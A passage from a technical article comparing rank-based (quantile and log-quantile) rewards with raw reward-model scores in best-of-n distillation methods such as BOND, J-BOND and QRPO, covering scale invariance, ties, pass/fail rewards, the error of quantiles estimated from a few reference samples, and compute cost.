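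Scales differ even more between reward models. In Matrenok and colleagues' experiments, training raised a Llama model's average score under the ArmoRM reward model from 0.152 to 0.197. In an example from Amini and colleagues, a different reward model gave four summaries of the same Reddit post scores ranging from 3.08 to 9.18. A β that suits one of these reward models would be wrong for the other by a factor of perhaps a hundred. Matrenok and colleagues note that with quantile rewards, β values are comparable across domains whatever the original scale.

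With raw scores, the β that corresponds to a given n also depends on the reward's units. With the log-quantile reward, n = 100 always corresponds to β = 1/99, or about 0.01. In their summarization experiments, Amini and colleagues paired n = 100 with β = 0.05 when training on raw scores, and a different reward model would have required another value. They add that reinforcement-learning algorithms are notoriously sensitive to the scale of rewards, which is a reason to fix the scale in advance.

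Developers still have to choose how far to move the policy. Sessa and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on raw scores with a standard policy-gradient method at β of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found the result quite sensitive to β. J-BOND doesn't require choosing β in advance, since its reward and KL divergence both rise steadily during training. The developer decides when to stop, how quickly the comparison policy follows the trained one, and how much weight to give an additional KL penalty.

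### The five responses under raw and ranked rewards

When the five responses score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 9, the raw-reward training target at β = 1 gives E, the top response, a probability of 99.9%. If E scores 2 instead of 9, its probability falls to 42.9%. The best-of-4 target gives E 59.0% in both cases because E still ranks first.

Ranking gives the top response less weight than the raw reward does when its lead is large, and more when its lead is small. The two methods give the same result at β = 1 when E scores about 2.65.

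Some of this difference comes from β alone, because the raw-reward optimum at β = 1 moves the policy by very different amounts in the two cases. The fourth column of the table removes that effect by choosing β for each row so that raw-reward training has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.607 nats.

| E's score | Raw reward, β = 1: probability of E | KL divergence at β = 1 | Raw reward at 0.607 nats: probability of E | Best-of-4: probability of E |
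|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 33.5% | 0.14 nats | 51.8% (β = 0.32) | 59.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 0.22 nats | 63.5% (β = 0.50) | 59.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 1.60 nats | 70.9% (β = 3.6) | 59.0% |

Matching the divergence narrows the range of E's probability from 33–100% to 52–71%, but under the raw reward E still gets more probability the further ahead it is. When E scores 1.6, barely more than D, the raw reward puts most of the probability on those two, with 38% on D, compared with 28% under best-of-4.

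When E scores 2, the five scores are evenly spaced and each equals 2.5q − 0.5. Training on them at β = 1 is the same as training on the linear quantile reward at β = 0.4. In general, when the base policy's scores are evenly spread, training on raw scores is the same as training on linear quantile rewards with a suitably adjusted β.

### Ties and pass/fail rewards

The invariance holds when scores tie, because a strictly increasing function keeps equal scores equal. With ties, however, the quantile depends on the convention for counting them, and the relation between the log-quantile reward and best-of-n no longer holds.

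The extreme case is a pass/fail reward, such as a check of the final answer. Suppose the base policy passes with probability p. If ties count as wins, a pass has quantile 1 and a failure has quantile 1 − p, a gap of p. If ties count as losses, the quantiles are 1 − p and 0, a gap of 1 − p. If ties count as half, they are 1 − p/2 and (1 − p)/2, a gap of one half. The linear quantile reward therefore has the same gap on easy and hard prompts only if ties count as half.

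With the logarithm and β = 1/3, which should reproduce best-of-4, the three conventions lead to very different policies:

| How a tie counts | Pass rate after training, p = 5% | Pass rate after training, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As a win | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| As half a win | 31.3% | 96.4% |
| As a loss | 100% | 100% |
| Actual best-of-4 | 18.5% | 93.8% |

Counting ties as wins gives almost no signal on hard prompts, since a failure already has a quantile of 0.95. Counting them as losses gives a failure a reward of minus infinity.

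The correction term that Sessa and colleagues derived for repeated responses solves this problem. If the developer computes both q and s directly from the tied scores, the corrected formula gives exactly the distribution of best-of-n with ties broken at random. At p = 5%, the correction raises the reward gap between pass and fail from 0.05 to 0.49. Sessa and colleagues trained without the term, but their reward models gave finely graded scores. With a pass/fail reward, the term provides most of the signal on hard prompts.

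Both published derivations of the best-of-n distribution break ties with a fixed order, which would be a poor choice for a pass/fail reward. If the order were alphabetical, for example, training would favour passing answers that come late in the alphabet over equally correct ones that come early.

QRPO also has trouble with ties, because its constant Z assumes that quantiles are evenly spread. On a pass/fail prompt with p = 5%, a failure has a quantile of 0.95, well above QRPO's threshold of 0.77 at β = 0.1. QRPO's target would therefore make failures six times as likely and passes ten times as likely, for a total probability of 626%. With the correct constant for this prompt, the threshold is 0.953 and the pass rate at the optimum is 8%.

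The correct constant depends on p, so it differs between prompts. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues estimate it directly from the reference samples. Their reward on LeetCode is the share of test cases that a program passes, which they treat as continuous. This is reasonable if the programs for a prompt have many different pass rates, but less so for a hard problem on which most programs pass no tests.

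### Rewards built from several scores

Developers often add up several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. The invariance then applies to the sum but not to the individual rewards. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for each. The first has the higher total, 3 to 2. If developers replace the safety model with one that ranks responses identically but gives scores three times as large, the second leads by 4 to 3, and the order of their quantiles reverses.

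An offset in one component still has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every sum for that prompt. Only the components' relative scales matter. The same applies to a length penalty, whose size per token is set in the units of the score, and to an average over several reward models.

Balashankar and colleagues note that weighted sums of rewards are known to lead to hacking of whichever reward dominates. They describe remedies such as capping the effect of individual rewards or reweighting the training data as requiring extensive tuning. Transforming each reward relative to a reference level also prevents one reward from dominating, but it implicitly treats the combination as a logical "and" and heavily penalizes a low score on any single reward.

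Ranking each component separately and adding the quantiles would restore the invariance for every component. It would also change the trade-off between them, because the worst safety failure could lower the total by at most one point, the same as the gap between the best and worst answers on helpfulness. The sum of two quantiles is not uniformly distributed, so a developer who wants best-of-n would have to rank the sums too.

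### Fitted and learned quantiles

Some implementations replace the count of comparisons with a smoother estimate, and the invariance may then not hold. For their summarization experiments, Amini and colleagues estimated the log-quantile from 200 reference samples, then fitted the curve −a·exp(−b·x), where x is the score, to get a smooth reward.

If the scores change from x to cx + d, with c positive, replacing b with b/c and a with a·exp(bd/c) gives every response the same reward as before. Fitting a curve separately to each prompt therefore keeps the rewards invariant to offsets and scales. Other increasing functions, such as σ, do not preserve this family of curves, so the fitted rewards change. A single curve fitted to all prompts would not remove even per-prompt offsets.

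The fitted curve also restores some dependence on the score's magnitude. Each drop of 1/b in the score multiplies the penalty by e, however few base-policy responses have scores in that interval.

Sessa and colleagues also mention the option of fitting a normal distribution to the scores, but the resulting quantiles are invariant only to the same limited set of changes. For the five responses, with E at 2, the fit puts D at quantile 0.76, close to the true 0.8. Raising E to 9 makes it an outlier that increases the mean and standard deviation, so the fit puts D at 0.39 although D's rank has not changed.

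In a summarization experiment with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the quantile from the text of the prompt and response, using a single reference sample per prompt to label each training example. The resulting policies had KL divergences and average log-quantiles very similar to those from direct counting. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the labels, which record only which of two responses scored higher. However, the predictor doesn't take the score as input, and its training doesn't force it to give the higher-scoring of two responses the higher quantile. Sessa and colleagues suggest enforcing that order as a possible improvement.

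In all these cases, the invariance covers the scale of a reward model's scores but not the order in which they rank responses. Retraining the reward model on new data or with a different random seed usually reorders some responses, which changes the quantiles. People also disagree about the order. Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters often agreed on fewer than 77% of comparisons.

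### The cost of ignoring magnitude

Suppose the five responses score 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Raw-reward training at β = 1 barely changes the policy, giving E a probability of 20.4%, while best-of-4 still gives E 59.0%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer E to A 51% of the time, even though the two responses are at opposite ends of the ranking.

The log-quantile reward moves the policy to a mean quantile of n/(n + 1) on every prompt, including prompts whose responses are all about equally good. The ranking on those prompts mostly reflects noise in the reward model, so training amplifies whatever features happen to score higher.

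A calculation with two prompts shows the size of this drawback. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second, and the reward model adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. Best-of-4 raises quality by 0.92 on the first prompt and 0.02 on the second, and moves the policy by a divergence of 0.64 nats on each. The second prompt therefore accounts for half of the total divergence but about 2% of the improvement.

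Raw-reward training reaches the same total divergence at β = 0.77, with 1.05 nats on the first prompt and 0.22 on the second. It raises quality by 1.30 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second, a total gain 39% larger than that of best-of-4.

This advantage depends on a score point meaning the same on both prompts. If the reward model's scores on the second prompt were ten times as large, raw-reward training with the same total divergence would use 95% of it on that prompt, and the total gain would fall to 0.34, about a third of what best-of-4 achieves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point difference should correspond to the same odds of preference on every prompt, so the scale carries information. Whether to discard it depends on how accurately the reward model has learned it. The calculation also assumes normal noise, which leaves out rare, very large errors.

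Ranking loses information at the top of the scale too. Responses at quantiles 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01 in either reward, no matter how much better the second one is. Matrenok and colleagues list as a limitation that quantiles become less informative when a model has improved far beyond its base policy. They propose training in rounds and updating the base policy between rounds.

Experiments comparing rank-based and raw-score rewards give ranking a modest advantage, though the methods compared also differ in other respects. In their film-review experiments, Amini and colleagues looked for the runs that no other run beat on both performance and closeness to the base policy. The log-quantile objective accounted for 50% of these runs whether performance was measured by win rate or by average score. Ordinary training on raw scores accounted for 4% by win rate and 33% by average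 score, which is the quantity it optimizes. The scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, so no response could be far ahead of the rest.

In a dialogue experiment by Balashankar and colleagues, a policy trained on the linear quantile reward also scored higher on average with the larger judge model than a policy trained on raw scores, when compared at the same KL divergence.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with REBEL, a method that trains on the difference between the raw rewards of two responses, which keeps their magnitude. They trained 225 models per method. In all four combinations of language model and chat dataset, the best QRPO model's average ArmoRM score was 0.001 to 0.004 higher than the best REBEL model's. On LeetCode, REBEL's average pass rate was 26.1%, lower than that of QRPO and also lower than that of DPO, which keeps only the order within each pair. QRPO learns from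 single responses, while REBEL and DPO learn from pairs, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of ranking.

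## The error of a quantile estimated from a few reference samples

In training, an estimate from k reference samples stands in for the exact quantile of a response y:

q̂(y) = (number of reference samples with a score ≤ r(y)) / k.

Each reference sample scores no higher than y with probability q(y), so the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a biased coin. The estimate equals q on average, and its variance is

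Var(q̂) = q(1 − q)/k.

The error is largest for a median response. With k = 16, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.125 at the median, 0.075 at quantiles 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.025 at 0.99. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. If a tie counts as half a win, as in the calibrated reward of Balashankar and colleagues, the variance falls by t/(4k), where t is the probability of a tie. This reduction is negligible for long responses.

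Some training runs use far fewer samples. Matrenok and colleagues used 20 on LeetCode, three on one chat dataset and one on the other. With one reference sample, the estimate is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for a median response.

The variance formula describes the error for one response, while the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error for all possible responses to a prompt at once. The largest gap between the estimated and true quantiles exceeds ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2kε²). Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956, and Massart found the best possible constant in 1990, as *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) recounts. Setting the bound to 5% and ε to 0.1 gives k = 185. Estimating the quantile of a single median response to the same precision takes only about 96 samples.

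With k = 16, the inequality guarantees only that the whole estimated curve is within 0.34 of the true one. An error of 0.1 also affects the log-quantile reward more at low quantiles. It hardly matters for a response at quantile 0.9, but the estimate for a response at 0.05 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15, and the reward varies greatly over that range.

### Taking the logarithm

Near a true quantile q, a small error in q̂ changes log q̂ by that error divided by q. Dividing the standard deviation of q̂ by q gives

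standard deviation of log q̂ ≈ √((1 − q)/(kq)).

The logarithm also introduces a bias. Because it is concave, an underestimate of q lowers the logarithm by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log q̂ is at most the logarithm of the average of q̂, which is log q. Amini and colleagues use this inequality to show that their estimator is biased, and note that it is still consistent, meaning that the error vanishes as k grows. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives a bias of about −(1 − q)/(2kq), which is −0.03 for a median response with k = 16. The bias shrinks as 1/k and the standard deviation more slowly, as 1/√k, so the random error dominates when k is large.

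The best-of-n distribution has a factor of qⁿ⁻¹, so its logarithm contains (n − 1) log q, and the target multiplies any error in log q̂ by n − 1. The table shows the result for k = 16 and n = 8.

| True quantile | Standard deviation of q̂ | Standard deviation of log q̂ (approximate) | Error in the log of the target probability, n = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 5.3 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1.75 nats |
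| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.58 nats |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.18 nats |

An error of 1.75 nats makes the target probability of a median response too high or too low by a factor of nearly six. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of three reasons for not choosing a large n from the start. The multiplication increases the differences between good and bad responses by the same factor as the error, so it does not make the reward itself noisier. But a larger n weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so the penalty restrains the policy less when an estimate is wrong.

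A policy close to the best-of-n target produces few median responses, so by the end of training the error near the top of the ranking matters more. At the winner's mean quantile, n/(n + 1), the error in the log of the target probability is (n − 1)/√(kn), or roughly √(n/k) nats, so k must grow in proportion to n to keep the error constant. The summarization runs of Amini and colleagues, with n = 100 and k = 200, had an error of about 0.7 nats at that quantile and 7 nats at the median.

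Distilling in rounds of best-of-2, each of which multiplies the error by only 1, reduces the error for responses near the top quantile. Three such rounds are equivalent to best-of-8. Suppose that each round uses 16 reference samples, that the errors are independent, and that the policy reaches its target exactly each time. For a response at quantile 8/9 of the original base policy, the combined error is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.36 nats for one round of best-of-8 using all 48 samples. For a median response, the errors are about equal, at 1.1 nats for three rounds and 1.0 for one. Rounds help at the top because the later reference samples come from an improved policy, so more of them land near the responses that the final policy will produce.

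### Responses below every reference sample

The estimate is zero, and its logarithm minus infinity, with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With k = 16, this happens 44% of the time for a response at quantile 0.05 and 85% of the time at 0.01. Among responses drawn from the base policy, the share with an estimate of zero is 1/(k + 1), because the response is as likely to rank last as each of the k reference samples. At the start of training, that is one response in 17, which is too many to ignore.

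Strictly speaking, the average of log q̂ is then minus infinity for every response below the top, whatever k is. The approximations above describe the estimate when zeros are too rare to occur in practice, so they fail for the first row of the table, where q̂ is zero 19% of the time.

The number that replaces zero has a large effect. Developers often use a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁶, just to prevent an error message. The table compares this constant with two other choices at k = 16.

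| Value used in place of zero | Reward when all 16 samples score higher | Average reward at q = 0.05 | Average reward at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | −13.8 | −7.5 | −12.2 |
| 1/32 (half a sample) | −3.5 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| 1/16 (one sample) | −2.8 | −2.6 | −2.8 |
| Exact log-quantile | | −3.0 | −4.6 |

With the tiny constant, a response that falls below all 16 samples gets a reward of −13.8, while one that beats only one sample gets −2.8. Training would depend heavily on a few unlucky responses. Using half a sample instead gives nearly the right average at quantile 0.05. At 0.01 it gives too high a reward, but 16 samples contain little information about quantiles that low.

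Probability theory offers a less arbitrary rule. Because base-policy quantiles are evenly spread, one can calculate the average log-quantile of all responses that beat exactly c of the k samples:

−[1/(c + 1) + 1/(c + 2) + … + 1/(k + 1)].

For k = 16, this gives −3.44 when c = 0, close to the half-sample value, and −0.06 when c = 16. The rule is exact only for responses from the base policy. Once training has improved the policy, the rule on average somewhat underestimates how good its responses are.

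The exponential curve that Amini and colleagues fitted to their estimates for summarization also solves the problem, since it assigns a finite reward to every score. Sessa and colleagues do not describe a replacement value for their summarization runs with 16 reference samples. One line of their paper indicates that they used the plain quantile, in which case training would not have needed a replacement value. But they also plot average log-quantiles estimated from 32 samples, and the estimated quantile would sometimes be zero.

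No formula can remove the bias with a fixed number of samples. The average of any reward calculated from k comparisons is a polynomial in q, which is finite at q = 0, while log q is not. An unbiased estimate is possible if the number of samples can vary. The developer draws reference samples one at a time until one scores no higher than the response. If j samples scored higher before that, the reward is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j), or zero if j = 0. Since at least i samples score higher with probability (1 − q)ⁱ, the average reward is the sum of −(1 − q)ⁱ/i over all i ≥ 1, which is the power series of log q. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling. Bad responses need many draws, an average of 100 for a response at quantile 0.01.

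### Responses above every reference sample

At the other end of the ranking, every response that scores higher than all k samples gets an estimate of 1. With k = 16, this happens 85% of the time for a response at quantile 0.99 and 98% of the time at 0.999. If both responses are compared with the same 16 samples, their estimates differ only when at least one sample scores between them, which happens 13% of the time. Telling the two apart 95% of the time would take about 330 samples.

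This loss of resolution matters more when n is large. At n = 8, the exact best-of-n target multiplies the probability of a response at quantile 0.999 by a factor 6% larger than it does for a response at quantile 0.99. At n = 100, the factor is 2.4 times as large, and an estimate from 16 samples usually misses this difference.

If a policy has reached the best-of-n target, its response beats all k reference samples with probability n/(n + k). The response is equivalent to the best of n draws from the base policy, which also produced the reference samples, so it beats them all when the top of the n + k draws is among the n. With n = 8 and k = 16, a third of the policy's responses already get the maximum reward. With n = 100 and k = 16, the share is 86%, and the reward no longer distinguishes among most of the policy's responses. The same maximum also limits what a reward outlier can gain.

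Estimating the variance by putting q̂ into q(1 − q)/k also gives zero when all samples score lower than the response, as if the quantile were known exactly. Yet a response at quantile 0.9 beats all 16 samples 19% of the time. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem in training on pass/fail rewards, where the algorithm estimates a prompt's success rate from a few attempts. If all attempts pass or all fail, the estimated variance is zero, and the noise in the estimates makes policy updates unstable. The remedy named in its title, a Beta–Bernoulli model, combines the observed counts with a prior distribution over the success rate. The averaging rule above for the log-quantile does the same with a uniform prior.

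Transforms that depend mainly on the top of the ranking are most sensitive to errors in q̂ there. For any transform Φ, the standard deviation of Φ(q̂) is approximately the slope of Φ at q times √(q(1 − q)/k). The function exp(10u), which Balashankar and colleagues used for best-of-4 decoding with 100 reference samples, is steepest at u = 1. Because it is convex, its estimates are biased upward, whereas the logarithm's are biased downward. For a response at quantile 0.9, the average of exp(10q̂) is 27% too high with 16 reference samples and 4% too high with 100.

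### J-BOND's two-sample reward

J-BOND has to work with only two reference samples per prompt. Sessa and colleagues chose this number because generating text is the main bottleneck when training draws new responses at every step. With two samples, log q̂ can only be 0, −0.69 or minus infinity, which they considered too noisy to be useful. They replaced it with a simpler reward:

reward = −log 16 (about −2.77) if the response scores below both reference samples, and 0 otherwise.

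A reference sample scores higher than the response with probability 1 − q, so both do with probability (1 − q)². The average reward over the draws of the two samples is therefore

−log 16 · (1 − q)².

The constant makes this average equal the true log-quantile at the median. For a penalty α, this requires α · (1 − 0.5)² = log 0.5, so α = 4 · log 0.5 = −log 16. Penalizing only the responses that score below both samples approximates the shape of the logarithm, which is steep at the bottom and much flatter at the top. Sessa and colleagues saw no gain from separately rewarding responses that fall between the two samples.

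| True quantile | log q | Average J-BOND reward | Standard deviation of the J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.28 |

The average follows log q closely from quantile 0.1 upward and flattens below that. It never goes below −2.77, so the log-of-zero problem does not arise.

For n = 2, two reference samples are enough to define a target close to the best-of-2 distribution. In this case β is 1, and the policy that maximizes the average J-BOND reward has a likelihood proportional to the base policy's times exp(−2.77 · (1 − q)²). For a continuous base policy, its mean quantile is 0.676, against 0.667 for best-of-2, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.21 nats, against 0.19. It draws 1.6% of its responses from the base policy's lowest tenth, against 1.0% for best-of-2.

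Estimating the quantile from two reference samples makes each reward noisy. At the start of training, a third of all responses get the penalty, and about 60% of the variance in rewards comes from which two reference samples the algorithm happened to draw. The other 40% comes from differences in quantile between responses. Averaging over many prompts and steps removes most of this noise. The other half of J-BOND's loss trains the policy to imitate the better of the two reference samples and does not use a quantile estimate.

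The reference samples come from a moving anchor, a copy of the policy whose weights shift a small fraction of the way toward the current policy's weights after every training step.

### Keeping raw rewards and estimating the normalizing constant

Another way to train on single responses would be to keep the raw scores and estimate the normalizing constant Z by averaging exp(r/β) over the reference samples. Matrenok and colleagues compared the noise of the two approaches to justify QRPO. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation d, exp(r/β) follows a lognormal distribution, and for large k

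standard deviation of β log Ẑ ≈ (β/√k) · √(exp(d²/β²) − 1).

At d = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The error in log Ẑ falls to about 1 nat only when k is of that size, hence the paper's loosely rounded figure of 10⁴⁰ samples. Any distribution with a long right tail causes the same difficulty, so the argument doesn't depend on normality.

The formula holds only when k is much larger than exp(d²/β²), so it does not apply to a handful of samples, where the highest score determines almost the whole estimate. With k = 16, d = 1, β = 0.1 and scores centred on zero, β log Ẑ averages about 1.5, while the true value is 5. Dividing this shortfall by β gives an error of 35 nats in the log-ratio the policy is meant to fit. The linear quantile reward has an error of at most 1.25 nats with the same k and β.

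This comparison favours quantiles more than it should, because the same β produces very different optimal policies in the two cases. With raw scores at d = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy has a KL divergence of 50 nats from the base policy, far more than the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with n = 60,000. With the linear quantile reward at β = 0.1, the divergence is 1.3 nats. Raw scores give the same divergence when β is about 0.62, and exp(d²/β²) is then only 13. With 100 reference samples, the error in log Ẑ is 0.35 nats, while the quantile's error, divided by its β of 0.1, is 0.5 nats for a median response and 0.3 nats at quantile 0.9. For normally distributed scores and equal KL divergence from the base policy, neither approach is clearly more precise.

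The case for quantiles is stronger when scores are not normally distributed. A single reward outlier among the reference samples can dominate Ẑ, but it changes a quantile estimate by at most 1/k. Matrenok and colleagues do not resolve the comparison for rewards with only a few possible values.

The whole problem concerns methods that, like QRPO, fit each response to a target value. A policy-gradient algorithm never needs Z.

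### Cached and fresh reference samples

The same number of reference samples can lead to different errors in training, depending on whether the developer reuses them. Amini and colleagues estimated the quantile function for each prompt once before training and used that estimate throughout. Matrenok and colleagues likewise generated and scored their reference samples in advance. J-BOND draws two new reference samples each time it uses a prompt.

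With cached samples, the error for a prompt never changes. If 16 cached samples are unusually good, the estimated quantiles of the policy's responses to that prompt are too low on every visit, and more training brings the policy closer to the wrong target. With fresh samples, the errors differ between visits and largely cancel. For the linear quantile reward they cancel completely in the long run, since q̂ is right on average, and eight visits with two fresh samples each give as accurate an average as 16 cached samples. For the logarithm, only the random part of the error cancels. A policy trained on log q̂ from fresh samples approaches the optimum for the average of log q̂, which includes its bias and the effect of whatever value replaces zero.

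Errors from cached reference samples can still cancel across prompts, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt and the errors on different prompts are independent. Matrenok and colleagues relied on this averaging. They made a single pass over the data, so training compared each response with its reference samples only once, and there were no later passes in which to draw new ones. A learned quantile model, such as the one Sessa and colleagues tested, also pools information across prompts.

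If several responses to the same prompt share reference samples, a response with a higher score never gets a lower quantile estimate, which helps when training compares them. With separate samples, the order can reverse. For responses at quantiles 0.8 and 0.9 with 16 separate samples each, the worse response gets the higher estimate 14% of the time. Fresh samples also preserve the order if all responses to a prompt within one training step share them.

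Caching also requires a fixed base policy. J-BOND's anchor changes after every step, so stored samples would soon come from an outdated policy.

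## Experiments on how many reference samples are needed, and their cost

The variance formulas give the error of an estimated quantile, but measuring how much that error harms a policy requires training runs. Two groups varied the number of reference samples, k, and measured the trained policies. Amini and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and Matrenok and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sessa and colleagues and Balashankar and colleagues each chose values of k and trained with them.

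### Estimated curves against a 600-sample curve

For their film-review experiments, Amini and colleagues used a public version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real review. The model completed the review, and the score was a classifier's probability that the result was positive.

They first checked the estimates by eye, plotting the estimated log-quantile against the score for k = 10 to 600 reference samples. They did this for three prompts, with negative, neutral and positive openings. The curves hardly changed after 200 samples, or after 100 for the negative prompt, whose scores were bunched at the low end. Bunching makes a curve look stable sooner, but it does not make ranks easier to estimate, because the error of an estimated quantile depends only on the true quantile and k.

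They then ran a numerical check on 5,000 prompts, using a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the curve from k samples with the curve from 600. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves and rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same when that gap is implausibly large for two samples from one distribution. The last two columns of the table are calculated with the standard large-sample formula for a test at the 5% level.

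| Samples (k) | Prompts rejected, as reported | Gap needed for rejection | Rejections expected if the 600 include the k samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 0.61 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.02% | 0.31 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 0.15 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.11 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03% |

The test cannot support Amini and colleagues' conclusion that 250 samples give the same curve as 600 for every prompt. With five samples, it rejects only if the curves differ by more than 0.61 at some point, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an estimate that put a median response at the very top of the ranking could pass. Passing then means only that the test had too little data to detect an error. With 250 samples, a gap of 0.10 would still pass.

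A more basic problem is that both sets of samples come from the same model, so the null hypothesis is true for every prompt and every rejection is a false alarm. With independent samples, a 5% test gives false alarms on about 5% of prompts whether k is 20 or 250. The average p-value among the rejected prompts was 0.02 or 0.03 at every k, as expected for false alarms at a 5% level.

The reported rate nevertheless falls as k grows, probably because the two sets of samples overlap. The paper does not state whether the 600 samples included the k samples. If they did, the two curves share data and the gap between them shrinks as k approaches 600, while the test still assumes independence. The last column gives the false-alarm rate that would result, calculated without any information about the language model, the scores or the prompts. This calculated rate is close to the reported rate from k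 = 20 upward. If this explanation is right, the same experiment on any other model would give almost the same percentages, and the figure of 250 does not indicate how many samples training needs.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound implies that, with 95% probability, a CDF estimated from 250 samples is within 0.086 of the true CDF everywhere.

### Policies trained with different values of k

A second experiment is more informative because it measures the trained policies. Amini and colleagues fixed n at 10, varied k, and fine-tuned the model with three random seeds. More reference samples generally gave a higher average reward and win rate. With 32 samples, the policy remained competitive with those trained on more, and the computation took ten minutes on a single 40 GB A100 GPU.

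With 32 samples and n = 10, the formula in the previous section gives an error of about 0.5 nats in the log of the target probability at the winner's mean quantile, and 1.6 nats for a median response. These errors did little harm here, perhaps because errors on different prompts cancelled. The result comes from one task with a very small model, and the same classifier supplied both the training reward and the evaluation. It also applies only to n = 10, and keeping the error at 0.5 nats with n = 100 would take nearly 400 samples per prompt.

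The quantiles only have to be estimated once. Generating and scoring the reference samples needs only forward passes through the two models, with no gradients, so it is easy to run in parallel. Once the quantile curves exist, looking up a value takes almost no time. Amini and colleagues found that their training loop took as long as the same loop with raw scores.

The quantile curves do not depend on n, so one set can be used for many runs. The film-review comparison covered eleven values of n from 1 to 512 with three seeds each, or 33 runs. BoNBoN needs n responses for each prompt. At n = 512, that is 2.56 million reviews for the 5,000 prompts, against 1 million for quantile curves with k = 200. This comparison partly overstates the saving at large n, because the error grows with n when k is fixed. With k = 200 and n = 512, the error is about 1.6 nats at the winner's mean quantile.

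Generating the reference samples once takes less compute than best-of-n sampling at inference only if the model serves enough queries. For 5,000 prompts, k = 32 requires 160,000 reference samples. Best-of-10 sampling uses nine extra generations per query, so it would reach the same number after about 18,000 queries. With k = 200, it would take about 111,000 queries. Both figures leave out the compute for training and assume that every generation takes the same amount of compute.

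### A quantile predictor trained on one sample per prompt

Sessa and colleagues tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries. The base policy was a version of T5, a Google language model, and the reward model, also built on T5, judged whether a summary followed from the article. They estimated each quantile from 16 reference samples and trained with n = 4, 8 and 16. In these runs, 16 samples were enough for training to move the policy toward the best-of-n distribution. They called the estimate very effective even with a limited number of samples, but they did not compare different numbers of samples, so we don't know whether 4 would have been enough or 64 would have been better.

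Every 500 training steps, they evaluated the policy with 32 samples per prompt. The number of samples matters less here because evaluation averages over many prompts, so random errors cancel. For a policy that exactly matched best-of-8, the true average log-quantile would be −0.125, and using 32 samples would bias the estimate by about −0.002.

Their appendix describes a cheaper estimator, the learned quantile model mentioned earlier. It starts as a copy of the base policy and outputs a number p between 0 and 1 for each prompt and response. The label z for a training example is 1 if its single reference sample scores no higher than the response and 0 otherwise. The loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction:

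−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)].

Since z equals 1 with probability q, the average loss is −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)], which is smallest at p = q. A single label is very noisy, but training on many examples moves the predictor toward the true quantile.

The predictor was trained alongside the policy, so its examples always came from the current policy. The close match reported earlier was with direct counting from 16 samples. The evaluation used 32 counted samples in both cases, so it did not rely on the predictor's own estimates. Sessa and colleagues did not run direct counting with a single sample, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the predictor from any tolerance that training may have for noisy estimates.

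The predictor replaces 15 of every 16 reference generations with a training pass through a model as large as the policy. This can be worthwhile because a language model generates text one token at a time but processes existing text in parallel. Sessa and colleagues thought the predictor was most promising when a developer can reuse it or train it in advance on a fixed number of samples, and they described their own version as naive. Amini and colleagues had a similar idea, a log-quantile function that learns from the similarity between prompts, but left it to future work.

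### Three generations per prompt in J-BOND

J-BOND keeps direct counting and cuts the number of samples to the minimum. At each step it generates three responses per prompt, one from the policy in training and two from the moving anchor. Sessa and colleagues used a batch of 128 prompts for the Gemma models, which makes 384 generations per step. Sixteen reference samples per prompt would have raised the total to 2,176. The standard policy-gradient method in their comparison used two policy samples per prompt, or 256 generations. J-BOND also needs a second copy of the model's weights to generate the anchor's responses.

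The compute per step is the same however far the developer wants to move the policy. Moving it further takes more rounds of best-of-2, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. In the XSum experiments, an earlier version that replaced the anchor every 1,000 steps, with n = 2 or 4 per round, reached essentially the same trade-off between log-quantile and KL divergence as direct training at n = 4, 8 and 16. The direct runs levelled off, sooner for smaller n, while the multi-round runs kept improving.

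Google used J-BOND to train open models as large as RecurrentGemma 9B. So two reference samples were enough to train models that Google released, but those runs do not show what more samples would have added.

### Where the training responses come from

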